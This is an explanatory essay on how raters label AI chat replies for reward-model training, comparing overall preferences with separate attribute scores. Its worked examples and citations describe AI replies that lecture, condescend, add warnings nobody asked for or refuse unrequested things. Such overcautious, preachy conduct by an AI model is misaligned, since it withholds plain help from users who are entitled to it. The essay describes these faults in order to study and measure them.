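# One overall preference or separate attribute ratings: how to label the interaction quality of AI replies

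## What raters are asked, and the qualities at stake

Developers of AI chat assistants rely on people to judge the assistants' replies. A rater reads what a user wrote and one or two candidate replies, then records a verdict. The developer uses many thousands of these verdicts to train a reward model, which scores replies roughly as the raters would, and then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sometimes a language model, called an LLM judge, takes the place of the human rater.

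Raters can be asked one broad question or several narrow ones. An overall preference is a choice of the better of two replies, all things considered. An attribute judgment is a score or a yes/no label for one named quality, such as accuracy or warmth, and several of these make up a decomposed judgment. The format probably matters little when only one reply is right, but it matters more when both are right and differ in how they treat the user.

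### One pair of replies, three labels

OpenAI (2025) gives a pair like this in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. A teenager complains, "my parents grounded me for coming home 15 minutes late". Reply A agrees that this feels harsh, says that many people have a similar story, and asks what might make the extra time indoors more bearable. Reply B explains that parents sometimes punish rule-breaking to teach responsibility, and suggests using the time for homework. OpenAI marks B as a violation because it "takes an almost lecturing tone". Neither reply contains anything false or dangerous.

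Suppose a rater has only a list of harm categories, meaning kinds of dangerous or offensive content such as violence or hate. The rater has nothing to tick for either A or B, so both pass and get identical labels.

Suppose the rater gives an overall preference. Most raters would presumably pick A, and the record would show only that the rater preferred A to B. Someone reading it later could not tell whether the rater disliked the lecture, liked the sympathy, or just prefers replies that end with a question.

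With five attribute scores the record is fuller. A plausible sheet, with made-up numbers, looks like this:

| Attribute (1 = very low, 5 = very high) | Reply A, sympathetic | Reply B, lecturing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Warmth | 5 | 2 |
| Preachiness | 1 | 4 |
| Condescension | 1 | 3 |
| Over-caution | 1 | 1 |

The sheet shows which qualities the replies differ on, but not which reply is better. A strict parent could agree with every number and still prefer B. The sheet also covers only the qualities that somebody thought to list. OpenAI's example has a third reply, which calls parents "drama" and suggests sneaking out of the window next time. That reply is warm and doesn't lecture or give needless warnings, so it might score as well as A on all five rows. OpenAI counts it as a violation too, because it undermines responsibility, but the sheet has no row for that.

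### Interaction quality and three ways to fail at it

A and B differ in interaction quality, meaning how well a reply treats the person it addresses, regardless of whether its content is correct or harmful. The Model Spec has an example of each of the three failures of interaction quality that matter most here.

- Preachiness is moral commentary or lecturing that the user did not ask for. A user wants racist jokes, and the assistant, besides declining, adds a reminder to treat everyone with kindness.
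- Condescension is treating the user as less able or less informed than they are. A user calls Massachusetts their favorite state, and the assistant points out that it is, strictly, a commonwealth.
- Over-caution is refusing, hedging or warning where the request does not call for it. A user wants copy that makes a competitor look bad, and the assistant declines to spread false information, which the user never proposed.

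In the jokes example, the reply that OpenAI approves of also refuses, but it gives its reason in one line and offers a different kind of humor. Preachiness is therefore separate from refusal, and a rater who records only whether the assistant refused would give the good and bad replies the same label.

The boundaries between the three qualities are less clear than the definitions suggest. OpenAI warns that excess hedges, disclaimers and reminders that the assistant is an AI may strike users as condescending, so a single sentence can count against a reply twice. Whether a warning is over-cautious also depends on the request. In the same document, OpenAI calls for a short disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions, and faults a reply that flatly tells a dizzy user which condition they have.

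Some researchers already label these qualities separately. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, lists OpenAI's rule against condescension as a separate statement. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave unsafe requests from fourteen harm categories to models that take spoken input, and measured the tone of the replies separately from toxicity and from the severity of any safety failure.

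Large rating projects don't always rate tone separately, though. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the rater instructions for a dataset that Nvidia commissioned, with more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters. Raters score each reply on five axes: correctness, coherence, simple versus complex language, brevity versus wordiness, and overall helpfulness. None of these is specifically about how a reply treats the user. Raters can flag over-caution with a checkbox for "unwarranted refusal", but it is listed under correctness. A rater who found a reply preachy would most likely have to lower its helpfulness score, where that judgment would be mixed with everything else.

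The same instructions use harm labels as a filter. Raters skip any task in which the user requests unsafe content or seeks medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's intent. They would skip a novelist's request for help with a scene in which a character improvises a bomb, for example. Such requests would probably draw the most refusals, warnings and moral asides, but raters never score the replies to them.

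### Formats differ on more than one axis

Labeling formats differ in two ways, which people often conflate by describing the choice as "preferences versus ratings". The rater answers either a single overall question or several attribute questions, and either compares two replies (a pairwise judgment) or scores one reply on a scale (an absolute judgment). Combining these options gives four formats.

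| | Pairwise: compare two replies | Absolute: score one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | "Which reply is better?" | "How good is this reply, from 1 to 5?" |
| Attribute | "Which reply is warmer? Which is less preachy?" | "How warm is this reply, from 1 to 5? How preachy?" |

All four formats are in use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 overall pairwise votes from Code Arena, a site where users prompt two hidden models and vote for the finished website they prefer. Attribute questions can also be pairwise. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), a paper on automatic slide-making, professionals compared two slide decks separately on content, coherence and design, and gave a reason each time. The first four axes in the HelpSteer3 instructions are absolute attribute ratings, and the fifth is an overall rating.

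*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected two kinds of overall judgment from raters: scores from 1 to 5 for the quality of single replies, and strong or weak preferences between pairs of replies to the same request. Because both are overall judgments, we can use any gap between the two sets of labels to learn something about how comparing replies differs from scoring them.

A third difference is how much of the conversation the label covers. In the HelpSteer3 instructions, raters read the whole exchange but judge only the assistant's last turn. This lets them catch some failures that build up over a conversation. For example, OpenAI holds that one apology per context is appropriate, and a rater needs to see the history to know that an apology is the fifth and mark it down.

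Many projects mix formats in one session. According to *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model from Cohere, raters first score each of two replies from 1 to 5, then can tag common failures, and then compare the replies on a five-option scale, with "much better" for either reply at the ends and a tie in the middle. The HelpSteer3 raters have no tie option. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) collected seven-point quality ratings and two narrower preferences, which it labels "listen" and "advice".

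Studies of rating formats usually compare one pairwise choice with a set of absolute attribute scores. These formats differ both in the number of questions and in whether raters compare replies or score each one alone, so either difference could explain different results.

Whether replies are judged in pairs or alone can matter a good deal, at least for LLM judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) told such judges to assess only how well replies followed instructions, then made some replies more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. The judges changed their verdicts more often when they compared two replies than when they scored each alone. They also tended not to declare ties between replies of matched quality. Human raters may behave differently. But if overall preferences reward flattery more than attribute ratings do, the cause might be the paired comparison rather than the overall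 question.

### From labels to a training signal

A reward model has to turn a rater's answer into a number, and the method depends on the format.

For pairwise choices the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that analysts also use to rank sports teams. Each reply gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

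$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the reward model currently gives the sympathetic reply 0.8 and the lecturing reply −0.3, the difference is 1.1. The sigmoid of 1.1 is about 0.75, so the model predicts that three in four raters will choose A. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.29, and a small adjustment pushes the two scores further apart. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.39, and a larger adjustment moves the scores in the opposite direction. Adding ten to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference.

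*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields this formula. Every reply has a fixed true value given its prompt. Each rater adds a personal bias to each reply's value and picks the reply with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails. Under these assumptions, 0.75 is the share of raters who would choose A. A large gap in scores then means that raters agree, not necessarily that they care much. The gap would be enormous even if every rater found the lecture only very slightly worse.

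They also point to a practical difference between ranking models and scoring replies. A public leaderboard ranked 130 models using over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A reply in a training set typically appears in only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate its score, so the reward model has to predict the score from features of the text that tend to go with winning. For A and B, those features could be warmth, the absence of a lecture or the closing question, and the label "A better than B" is consistent with any of them.

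Raters can also report how strong their preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same replies. They tried multiplying the penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which makes a strong preference move the scores more than a weak one.

For absolute ratings, the reward model uses regression instead. It predicts the rating itself, and the penalty is the squared error. If the rater gave reply B a 4 for preachiness and the model predicted 2.5, the penalty is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. With five attributes, the model makes five predictions per reply and learns from all five errors.

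In the Nvidia experiments, regression models typically gave scores within the raters' scale of 0 to 4, where each point has a stated meaning. One Bradley-Terry model, however, gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on a standard test. Wang and colleagues note that such a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

Developers can turn ratings into pairwise labels by calling the higher-rated reply the winner, but this loses information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of two pairs of replies, one rated 1 and 5 and the other 2 and 3. Both pairs get the same label after conversion.

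Five predicted scores don't by themselves determine which reply is better. To train an assistant, the developer normally needs one number per reply, and the simplest way to get it is to multiply each attribute score by a weight and add up the results. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy, 0.2 for warmth, −0.2 for preachiness, and −0.1 each for condescension and over-caution, the scores on the sheet above give A a total of 2.6 and B a total of 1.2. With all the weight on accuracy, they tie at 5. A rater who gives an overall preference does this weighing implicitly, but with attribute scores somebody else has to choose the weights, unless the developer trains on a single rating of overall helpfulness.

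Fixed weights are a weakness because the right weights vary with the request. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous reply and hardly at all for a math problem. Wang and colleagues therefore added a small network that sets the weights for nineteen attributes based on the prompt. They trained this network with the Bradley-Terry formula on ten datasets of pairwise preferences, so a reward model built on attribute ratings gets its weights from pairwise choices. Its score for any one prompt is still a weighted sum, with no term for an attribute interaction, where the value of one attribute depends on the level of another.

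## The case for asking one overall question

People who favor one overall question argue that quality belongs to the whole reply and can't be found by adding up separate values for warmth and clarity. In their view, how a warm sentence comes across depends on the rest of the reply, the request, and what the assistant said earlier. A rater who picks the better of two replies takes all this into account without having to describe it.

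Developers usually combine separate scores with a weighted sum, and rubrics (written lists of criteria) work in much the same way. An LLM judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the total weight of those criteria as a share of the available points. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that this method assumes each criterion contributes independently and linearly. Decision theorists worked out decades ago when such a sum can match a person's preferences.

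### When separate scores can be added up

Suppose a reply has n attributes, at levels x₁ to xₙ. A person's preferences are additive if each attribute has its own value function and the person always prefers the reply with the higher total:

$$v(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \cdots + v_n(x_n)$$

The functions can have any shape, so the first bit of warmth might add a lot to the total and the next bit nothing. A weighted sum of raw scores is the special case in which every function is a straight line, so if no additive formula fits, no set of weights fits either.

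A sum can match the preferences only if they satisfy mutual preferential independence. Take any group of attributes and hold the others fixed. The person's ranking of the possible settings of the group must stay the same whatever the fixed levels are. In symbols, let a and b be two settings of the group, let c and d be two settings of the remaining attributes, and read ≿ as "at least as good as". Then for every group and all such settings:

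$$(a, c) \succsim (b, c) \;\Rightarrow\; (a, d) \succsim (b, d)$$

For a single attribute, this means that if more warmth improves an accurate reply, it must also improve an inaccurate one. For a group of two or more, the condition restricts trade-offs. A rater willing to give up a little accuracy for a lot of warmth must be willing whether or not the reply is preachy.

A sum needs this because the setting c adds the same amount to both sides of the first comparison, and d adds the same amount to both sides of the second. Both cancel, so each comparison depends only on a and b.

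Independence is also sufficient, given some technical conditions, though this is harder to prove. The economist Gerard Debreu proved a version in a 1960 paper, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. David Krantz and colleagues gave an algebraic treatment in 1971, and many decision analysts cite a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Bouyssou and Pirlot list the conditions in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to this theory for decisions with multiple criteria. At least three attributes must matter to the person. The scales must be fine enough for a gain on one attribute to offset a loss on another exactly, and no difference on one attribute may be infinitely large compared with a difference on another. If only two attributes matter, the person's indifferences must also satisfy a consistency requirement called the Thomsen condition.

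Rating forms with five-point scales are not that fine. On finite scales, a sum still requires independence, but independence no longer guarantees that a sum exists. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with two attributes, one with levels *a*, *b* and *c*, the other with levels *d*, *e* and *f*. A person whose complete ranking satisfies independence prefers *af* to *be*, *be* to *cd*, *ce* to *bf*, and *bd* to *ae*. In a sum, the first two preferences imply that *a* + *f* is greater than *c* + *d*, and the last two imply the reverse.

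Adding attribute scores that were collected separately can also give the wrong ranking, even when the preferences satisfy independence. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, imagine a person who values a span of life at its health quality times the square root of its length in years, with consumption held constant. These preferences satisfy independence because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if an analyst asks about health and length separately, the person will naturally report values proportional to health and to the square root of length. Adding those values can rank one span of life above another that the person prefers.

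Suppose health runs from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years, and both sets of values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. The sum then ranks one year in perfect health (0.57) above 25 years at half quality (0.54). But the person prefers the 25 years, which are worth 2.5 by their own formula, while the year is worth 1. Other weights would rank this pair correctly but get other pairs wrong. Scoring warmth and accuracy on separate scales could cause the same problem, even if the raters' preferences pass the independence test.

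### A warm reply, a simple reply, and a condescending one

An invented example shows how independence can fail. An adult asks an assistant why the balance on a new mortgage falls so slowly. The reply can be warm or not, and it can simplify the explanation or not. A rater values the four possible replies like this:

| | Not simplified (0) | Simplified (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Not warm (0)** | 2 | 3 |
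| **Warm (1)** | 3 | 1 |

Adding warmth to the technical explanation raises its rating from 2 to 3. Simplifying the cool explanation raises its rating by the same amount, since most people don't want an amortization formula. But when the explanation is both warm and simple, the assistant sounds like someone explaining money to a child, and the rater finds this condescending and gives it a 1.

Adding the parts ranks the warm, simplified reply first, although it is the worst. The base value is 2, and warmth and simplification each seem to be worth 1, so the sum predicts 4 for that reply.

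Better weights wouldn't help. In any weighted sum, warmth must have the same effect whether or not the reply is simplified, but here it adds 1 in one case and subtracts 2 in the other. A least-squares fit to all four values gives 2.75 for the cool technical reply, 2.25 for each of the two good replies, and 1.75 for the condescending one. This formula ranks the worst reply last, but only because it gives warmth and simplicity small negative weights, which also put the cool technical reply above both good ones.

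Attribute interactions can be milder than this. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives an example in which having both health and wealth is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. Wealth adds 3 for a healthy person but only 1 for a sick one, so the values aren't additive. But wealth is always an improvement, and a sum that gives 2 points for health and 1 for wealth still ranks the four cases correctly. The sum misstates only how much better one case is than another.

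The case for one overall question depends a lot on how often an attribute's effect reverses, and the decision literature supports it only partly. According to *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016), independence of each single attribute from the rest "is generally satisfied in practice". Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, find such independence natural for purchases, where higher quality is typically better whatever the other features are. They say that full mutual independence, which also covers trade-offs, rarely holds. Neither paper is about conversation, though, and warmth is probably more prone to reversals than the speed of a hard drive, because a reply can easily be too warm.

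### A warning that changes sign

Even if the attributes of a reply never clash, their importance can change with the request. When a user asks whether bleach and another cleaner will work better together on a stain, a reply that warns of toxic gas is much better than one that doesn't. But a reminder to stay safe and seek help if thoughts of harm arise only irritates a user who asked how to kill a frozen program.

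A score sheet with a row for "contains a safety warning" records the same thing in both cases, but any fixed weight on that row is wrong for one of the two users. Averaging hurts the user who most needs the warning. Suppose a warning is worth +5 for the question about cleaners and −1 for the question about the program, and one request in a hundred is like the first. The average value of a warning is then −0.94, and a developer who used it as the weight would penalize every warning, including the one about toxic gas.

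Here the weight depends on context, and a developer can handle that by letting the weights vary with the prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with their small weighting network. That doesn't help with the mortgage example, because all four replies answer the same request and so get the same weights.

Another remedy is to build the context into the attribute's definition. Over-caution is already defined this way, so it counts against a reply in every context. The gas warning scores low on over-caution, and the reminder about the frozen program scores high. This works, but the rater now has to decide what the request calls for, which is a good part of the overall judgment that the score sheet was supposed to break up.

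Researchers have also developed formal ways to record preferences that hold only under certain conditions. *CP-nets* (2011) deals with statements that, given particular levels of other attributes, one level of an attribute is better than another, all else being equal. For example, a rater could say that a warning is better than no warning when the request involves chemicals. Such statements are easy to accept because the rater commits to so little. An overall preference would also show whether the rater thinks a clear reply without the warning is better than a muddled reply with it, which these statements leave open.

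### One caveat is fine, ten are not

The value of a sentence also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. Suppose a user with a sore knee asks ten questions, and the assistant ends every answer with advice to see a doctor. If the advice is worth +1 the first time, 0 the second time, and −1 each time after that, the total over the ten answers is −7. A rater who saw each answer without the earlier conversation would give the advice +1 every time, for a total of +10.

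This is also a failure of independence, but between turns rather than attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a diner who would choose pizza over steak on any one day but likes variety. If today's meal is pizza, the diner prefers steak tomorrow, and if today's meal is steak, the diner prefers pizza tomorrow. No values assigned to tomorrow's meal without regard to today's can produce both preferences.

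Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) make the same point about chatbots in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They argue that raters need many turns to notice faults such as repetition and contradiction. But when the researchers compared labels for each turn with labels for whole conversations, neither kind was best in every case.

The ten caveats support asking about the whole conversation more than asking a single question. A rater could read all ten answers and score them on an attribute called repetitiveness. But a rater who gives an overall preference between two versions of the tenth answer, without reading the other nine, will miss the repetition.

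### Adding the missing attribute

People who favor attribute scores have a good reply to the mortgage example. The score sheet had two rows, and the rater was responding to a third quality, condescension. Add a row for it, scored 1 when the reply is both warm and simplified and 0 otherwise, and give it a weight of −3:

$$v = 2 + \text{warmth} + \text{simplification} - 3 \times \text{condescension}$$

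The formula correctly gives 2 for the cool technical reply, 3 for each of the good replies, and 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1 for the condescending one. The −3 is the attribute interaction, the difference between the actual 1 and the 4 predicted without it.

Decision analysts have long defended additive models by blaming failures of independence on badly structured attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors consider this almost the only cause. On this view, if a diner likes variety, the analyst should list variety as an attribute.

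A developer can also keep the original rows and score some of them jointly. Engel and Wellman use a form called generalized additive independence, which adds up values for possibly overlapping groups of attributes. For the mortgage reply, the developer would use one table of values for warmth and simplification together, plus separate values for each of the other attributes. With five attributes on five-point scales, a plain sum needs 25 values, a sum with one joint pair needs 40, and a table of every possible combination needs 3,125. In simulated auctions, letting traders express such dependencies produced significantly better deals in most circumstances than approximating their preferences with a plain sum.

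Some set of attributes will always add up to the right score, if only because a developer could add an attribute called "overall quality" and give it all the weight. So the mortgage example doesn't show that decomposition is impossible. The disagreement is over whether people can find a useful set of attributes without resorting to this, and how they would know they had found it.

The repair was easy in the mortgage example because the table already contained the bad reply's overall value of 1, which showed that something was missing. With only the scores for warmth and simplification, a developer would have had no reason to look for a third attribute.

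### Qualities that nobody has listed

An overall preference can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. If a reply annoys raters for a reason they can't name, the annoyance still affects their choice. Raters who score separate attributes can report only what the form asks about. OpenAI's reply that calls parents "drama" and suggests sneaking out could score well on all five rows of a reasonable-looking form.

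People are not good at listing everything they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked participants in three studies what they wanted from a decision that mattered to them. The participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant, and they rated the missing objectives as almost as important as the ones they had listed. The paper reports the same pattern in a real strategic decision at a technology firm. If people omit that much about their own decisions, people writing a rating form for strangers' conversations will probably omit a good deal too.

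*Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) describes later experiments that improved people's lists by giving them category names, or by challenging them to do better and warning them that important items were missing. Both methods produced longer lists of the same quality, but neither provides a way to know when a list is complete.

Something similar happens when people evaluate language models. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, lets users edit them, and asks users to mark some outputs good or bad. They watched nine industry practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and some revised their earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and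 conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before judging outputs.

That conclusion may be a little strong for evidence from nine people on one task. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also finds that participants added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, but asks how much of this is genuine drift rather than a response to quirks of those outputs. A criterion that someone invents to explain one odd reply may be no use for judging later ones.

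If people discover criteria by looking at replies, developers can make the search systematic. *RubricCraft* (2026) calls a rubric incomplete when attempts at a task differ materially in some respect that no criterion covers. Its method generates many attempts, compares them, and flags differences that have no effect on the current scores. This would probably catch the mortgage problem if some replies were condescending and others weren't. If a model talked down to users in every attempt, there would be no difference to flag. (Pairwise preferences have the same blind spot, because a rater who must choose between two condescending replies can't reject both.)

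A study of legal work provides direct evidence that overall choices capture more than lists. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. A model wrote each piece to match one of three quality levels. For each task, a lawyer either scored the pieces against a rubric written by legal experts or chose between them in pairs. The ranking from pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria were ties, so a single criterion usually did not separate a better piece from a worse one.

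Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may recognize qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgment without being able to list them in advance. Their data give this explanation only weak support. They created the quality levels by instructing the model on six named qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, so the qualities the rubrics missed had already been listed. The advantage in individual judgments was also smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have the most tacit knowledge. Finally, the lawyers scored documents one at a time on the rubrics but compared two for the overall choice, and they may simply have found comparing easier.

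Length is another problem. The better pieces were usually longer, so the researchers had the weaker pieces rewritten to reverse this and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about two-thirds of the margin by which the lawyers' choices beat chance was associated with length. They add that better legal work may be longer because treating edge cases carefully takes space. But the lawyers could equally have been choosing documents partly for their length alone.

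An overall question lets in everything the rater responds to, including things the rater should ignore. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate colleges and job applicants, either overall or one characteristic at a time. Participants preferred giving overall ratings, and the researchers tested whether this was because overall ratings make it easier to slip in appealing but illegitimate criteria. In the two college studies, the combined separate ratings tracked the characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. They also agreed better with participants' own paired comparisons when there were 10 options, but not when there were 60. Because paired comparisons were the standard, this counts against asking for an overall rating from 1 to 5 more than against asking which of two replies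 is better.

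## The case for rating attributes separately

People who favor attribute scores can accept that an overall preference takes in the whole reply, but they object that it limits what the developer can learn from the rating. For example, a rater may dislike a reply's lecturing but still pick it because it had the facts right. The developer then sees which reply the rater picked, but not that the rater disliked the lecturing.

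### At most one bit

Information theorists measure how much an answer tells us in bits. The answer to a yes/no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one of them was more likely. If p is the chance of one answer, the average information is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If three in four raters would choose the sympathetic reply to the grounded teenager, a single choice carries 0.81 bits of information on average. Ten thousand choices carry at most 10,000 bits, enough to store about 200 words of plain text.

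By comparison, five scores for each of two replies, on five-point scales, can carry up to 23 bits. Real score sheets carry much less, because most decent replies get the same accuracy score and preachiness and condescension will often rise and fall together. A preference can also carry more information if the developer offers more options, up to 2.3 bits for a five-option scale from "much better" to "much worse".

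So the count of bits is a fairly weak argument on its own. A stronger one is that an overall preference comes without a reason, as with the grounded teenager. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding caveats where a plain yes or no would be correct. Horn wonders whether the cause is training against flattery, imitation of how knowledgeable people talk, or a reward for the caveats themselves. This is one user's impression, but a developer who had only overall preferences would also have to guess the cause.

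The extra questions also take time to answer. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, had people compare pairs of AI-generated images, both overall and on eight attributes such as brightness and distortion. The overall question took 53 seconds on average, and the eight attribute questions took 186 seconds in total. Many of the attribute answers gave little information, since raters were unsure 74% of the time which image was more chaotic and 99% of the time which was funnier. Chat replies may be easier to tell apart on the qualities that matter, but a long form doesn't guarantee much information.

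### How the preachier reply wins 59 times in 100

An invented example shows how a choice can mislead. Suppose raters like accuracy and dislike preachiness, and care twice as much about accuracy. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two replies' scores is the log-odds that a rater picks the first one, meaning the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Let that be:

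$$\text{log-odds} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy difference}) - 1 \times (\text{preachiness difference})$$

In every pair, the replies differ by one point on each attribute. The model that wrote them tends to moralize in its thorough replies, so the more accurate reply is also the preachier one in 80 of 100 pairs and the less preachy one in the other 20.

| Number of pairs | The preachier reply is | Its log-odds of winning | Its chance of winning | Expected wins |
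|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | more accurate | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% | 58.5 |
| 20 | less accurate | −2 − 1 = −3 | 5% | 0.9 |

The preachier reply wins about 59 of the 100 pairs, even though its preachiness counts against it in every pair. If the replies in each pair were equally preachy and their accuracy were unchanged, the replies that had been preachier would win about 73.

The raters reasonably put up with a lecture to get a correct answer, as most people would. But a reward model trained on their choices, if it could detect preachiness and not accuracy, would learn a weight of about +0.38 for preachiness, when the true weight is −1. This is plausible because spotting a moralizing sentence is much easier than checking a claim about mortgage law. Training the assistant on that reward model would push it to moralize everywhere, including on requests where the lecture comes with no gain in accuracy.

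A reward model that could detect both qualities in the text would avoid this mistake, and could learn the weights 2 and −1 from the choices alone. The example therefore matters only to the extent that reward models are bad at detecting good qualities that accompany a bad one.

With attribute labels, the developer can calculate the weights of accuracy (*a*) and preachiness (*p*) in raters' preferences without relying on the reward model. When the more accurate reply is also preachier, it wins 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1, so *a* + *p* = 1. When the more accurate reply is less preachy, it wins 95% of the time, which is a log-odds of 3, so *a* − *p* = 3. Adding the equations gives *a* = 2, and then *p* = −1. Logistic regression can estimate the weights of many attributes at once.

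This calculation needs the overall choices as well as the attribute labels, because the labels alone don't show how much a rater cares about each attribute. That makes it an argument for collecting both. It also needs a lot of data. With 100 pairs, the estimate of the preachiness weight has a standard error of about 0.5, mostly because the two qualities conflict in only 20 of the pairs. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the error falls to about 0.05.

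If the more accurate reply were preachier in all 100 pairs, the developer would have only the first equation, *a* + *p* = 1. The true weights satisfy it, but so do an accuracy weight of 0 and a preachiness weight of 1, which would mean that raters like preachiness and don't care about accuracy. No label format can separate the two qualities in that case. The developer would need different replies, for instance by having someone cut the preaching from the accurate ones.

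### Finding out what raters disagree about

Suppose ten raters compare the two replies to the grounded teenager. Six choose the sympathetic reply and four choose the lecturing one. A developer who sees only these choices might attribute the split to careless rating or to the two replies being about equally good.

Preachiness scores could better explain the disagreement. If the six raters gave the second reply a 4 or 5 for preachiness and the other four gave it a 1 or 2, they disagree about what counts as preachy, and a clearer definition or a few worked examples might help them agree. If all ten gave it a 4, the four may think a teenager who came home late would benefit from a lecture. No definition will settle that, so the developer has to decide whose view the assistant should follow, or whether its approach should depend on the user.

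This only works if raters can score preachiness without their general impression of the reply leaking into the score (a halo effect).

Attribute scores also help a developer compare one version of a model with the next. Suppose a new version beats the old one in 55% of overall comparisons, but its average preachiness score rises from 1.8 to 2.6. A developer who saw only the overall result would probably release the new version. A separate preachiness score would give them a chance to notice the increase, which gains in other qualities hide in the overall result.

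Developers already track some faults separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October model update, has separate sections on hallucinations, jailbreaks and deceptive interactions with users. Tone is harder to track. In release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, OpenAI says problems with tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", and credits user feedback for the changes it made.

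Written behavior rules can also serve as the list of things to measure. *SpecEval* covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 written statements, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. An overall score for each model would not have shown which rules the model broke.

### Weights that a developer can state

When a developer trains on overall preferences alone, the raters' choices implicitly set the penalty for preachiness. With attribute scores, the developer can choose the penalty and justify it. In the invented example, the raters' weight is −1. A developer might think this is too small because raters read each reply only once and underestimate how tiresome lectures become for someone who uses the assistant every day. A weight of −2 would make an accurate, preachy reply tie with a less accurate reply that doesn't preach. At −3, the less accurate reply would win, which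 few users would want.

A developer can also set limits that apply regardless of a reply's other qualities. They might reject any reply that scores 4 or more on preachiness, however accurate it is, and have the model try again. They can't enforce a rule like this using overall preferences unless every rater happens to apply it.

OpenAI's Model Spec contains priorities of this kind, although they govern instructions to the model and are not weights in a reward formula. Each rule has a level of authority, and when two rules conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Users can't override the top levels. Hints in the conversation can override rules at the lowest level, called guidelines, so a list of rules can allow for context. If a user asks for a roast, OpenAI wants the model to follow that request over its lower-authority rule against abuse.

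The rules can also differ by audience. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Similarly, a developer with attribute scores could give safety reminders more weight for a 14-year-old than for a 40-year-old, and could tell both users about the difference.

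### The faults that developers name

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives a good idea of what a list of interaction faults might contain. It tells the model to avoid "condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language", and to help without over-explaining or diagnosing the user. Refusals should never be preachy. Besides the examples of preachiness, condescension and over-caution described earlier, OpenAI marks all of these replies as violations:

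| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgmental refusal | "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that," in answer to a request for a graphic sex scene |
| Presumptuous judgment | Advising a user who wants help with algebra to turn off the television first |
| Excessive optimism | Telling someone who struggles to draw faces that they are probably better than they think |
| Playing down good news | Asking a user who has just got into law school whether they feel ready for all the work |
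| Ignoring grief | Telling a user whose father died that they can keep dwelling on it or move forward |

Some of these distinctions are very fine. For the sex scene, OpenAI approves of a reply that begins "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" and then offers a milder version. The reply it rejects also refuses and apologizes, so a rater would need to be sensitive to tone, or have good examples, to notice that only one of them sounds disapproving.

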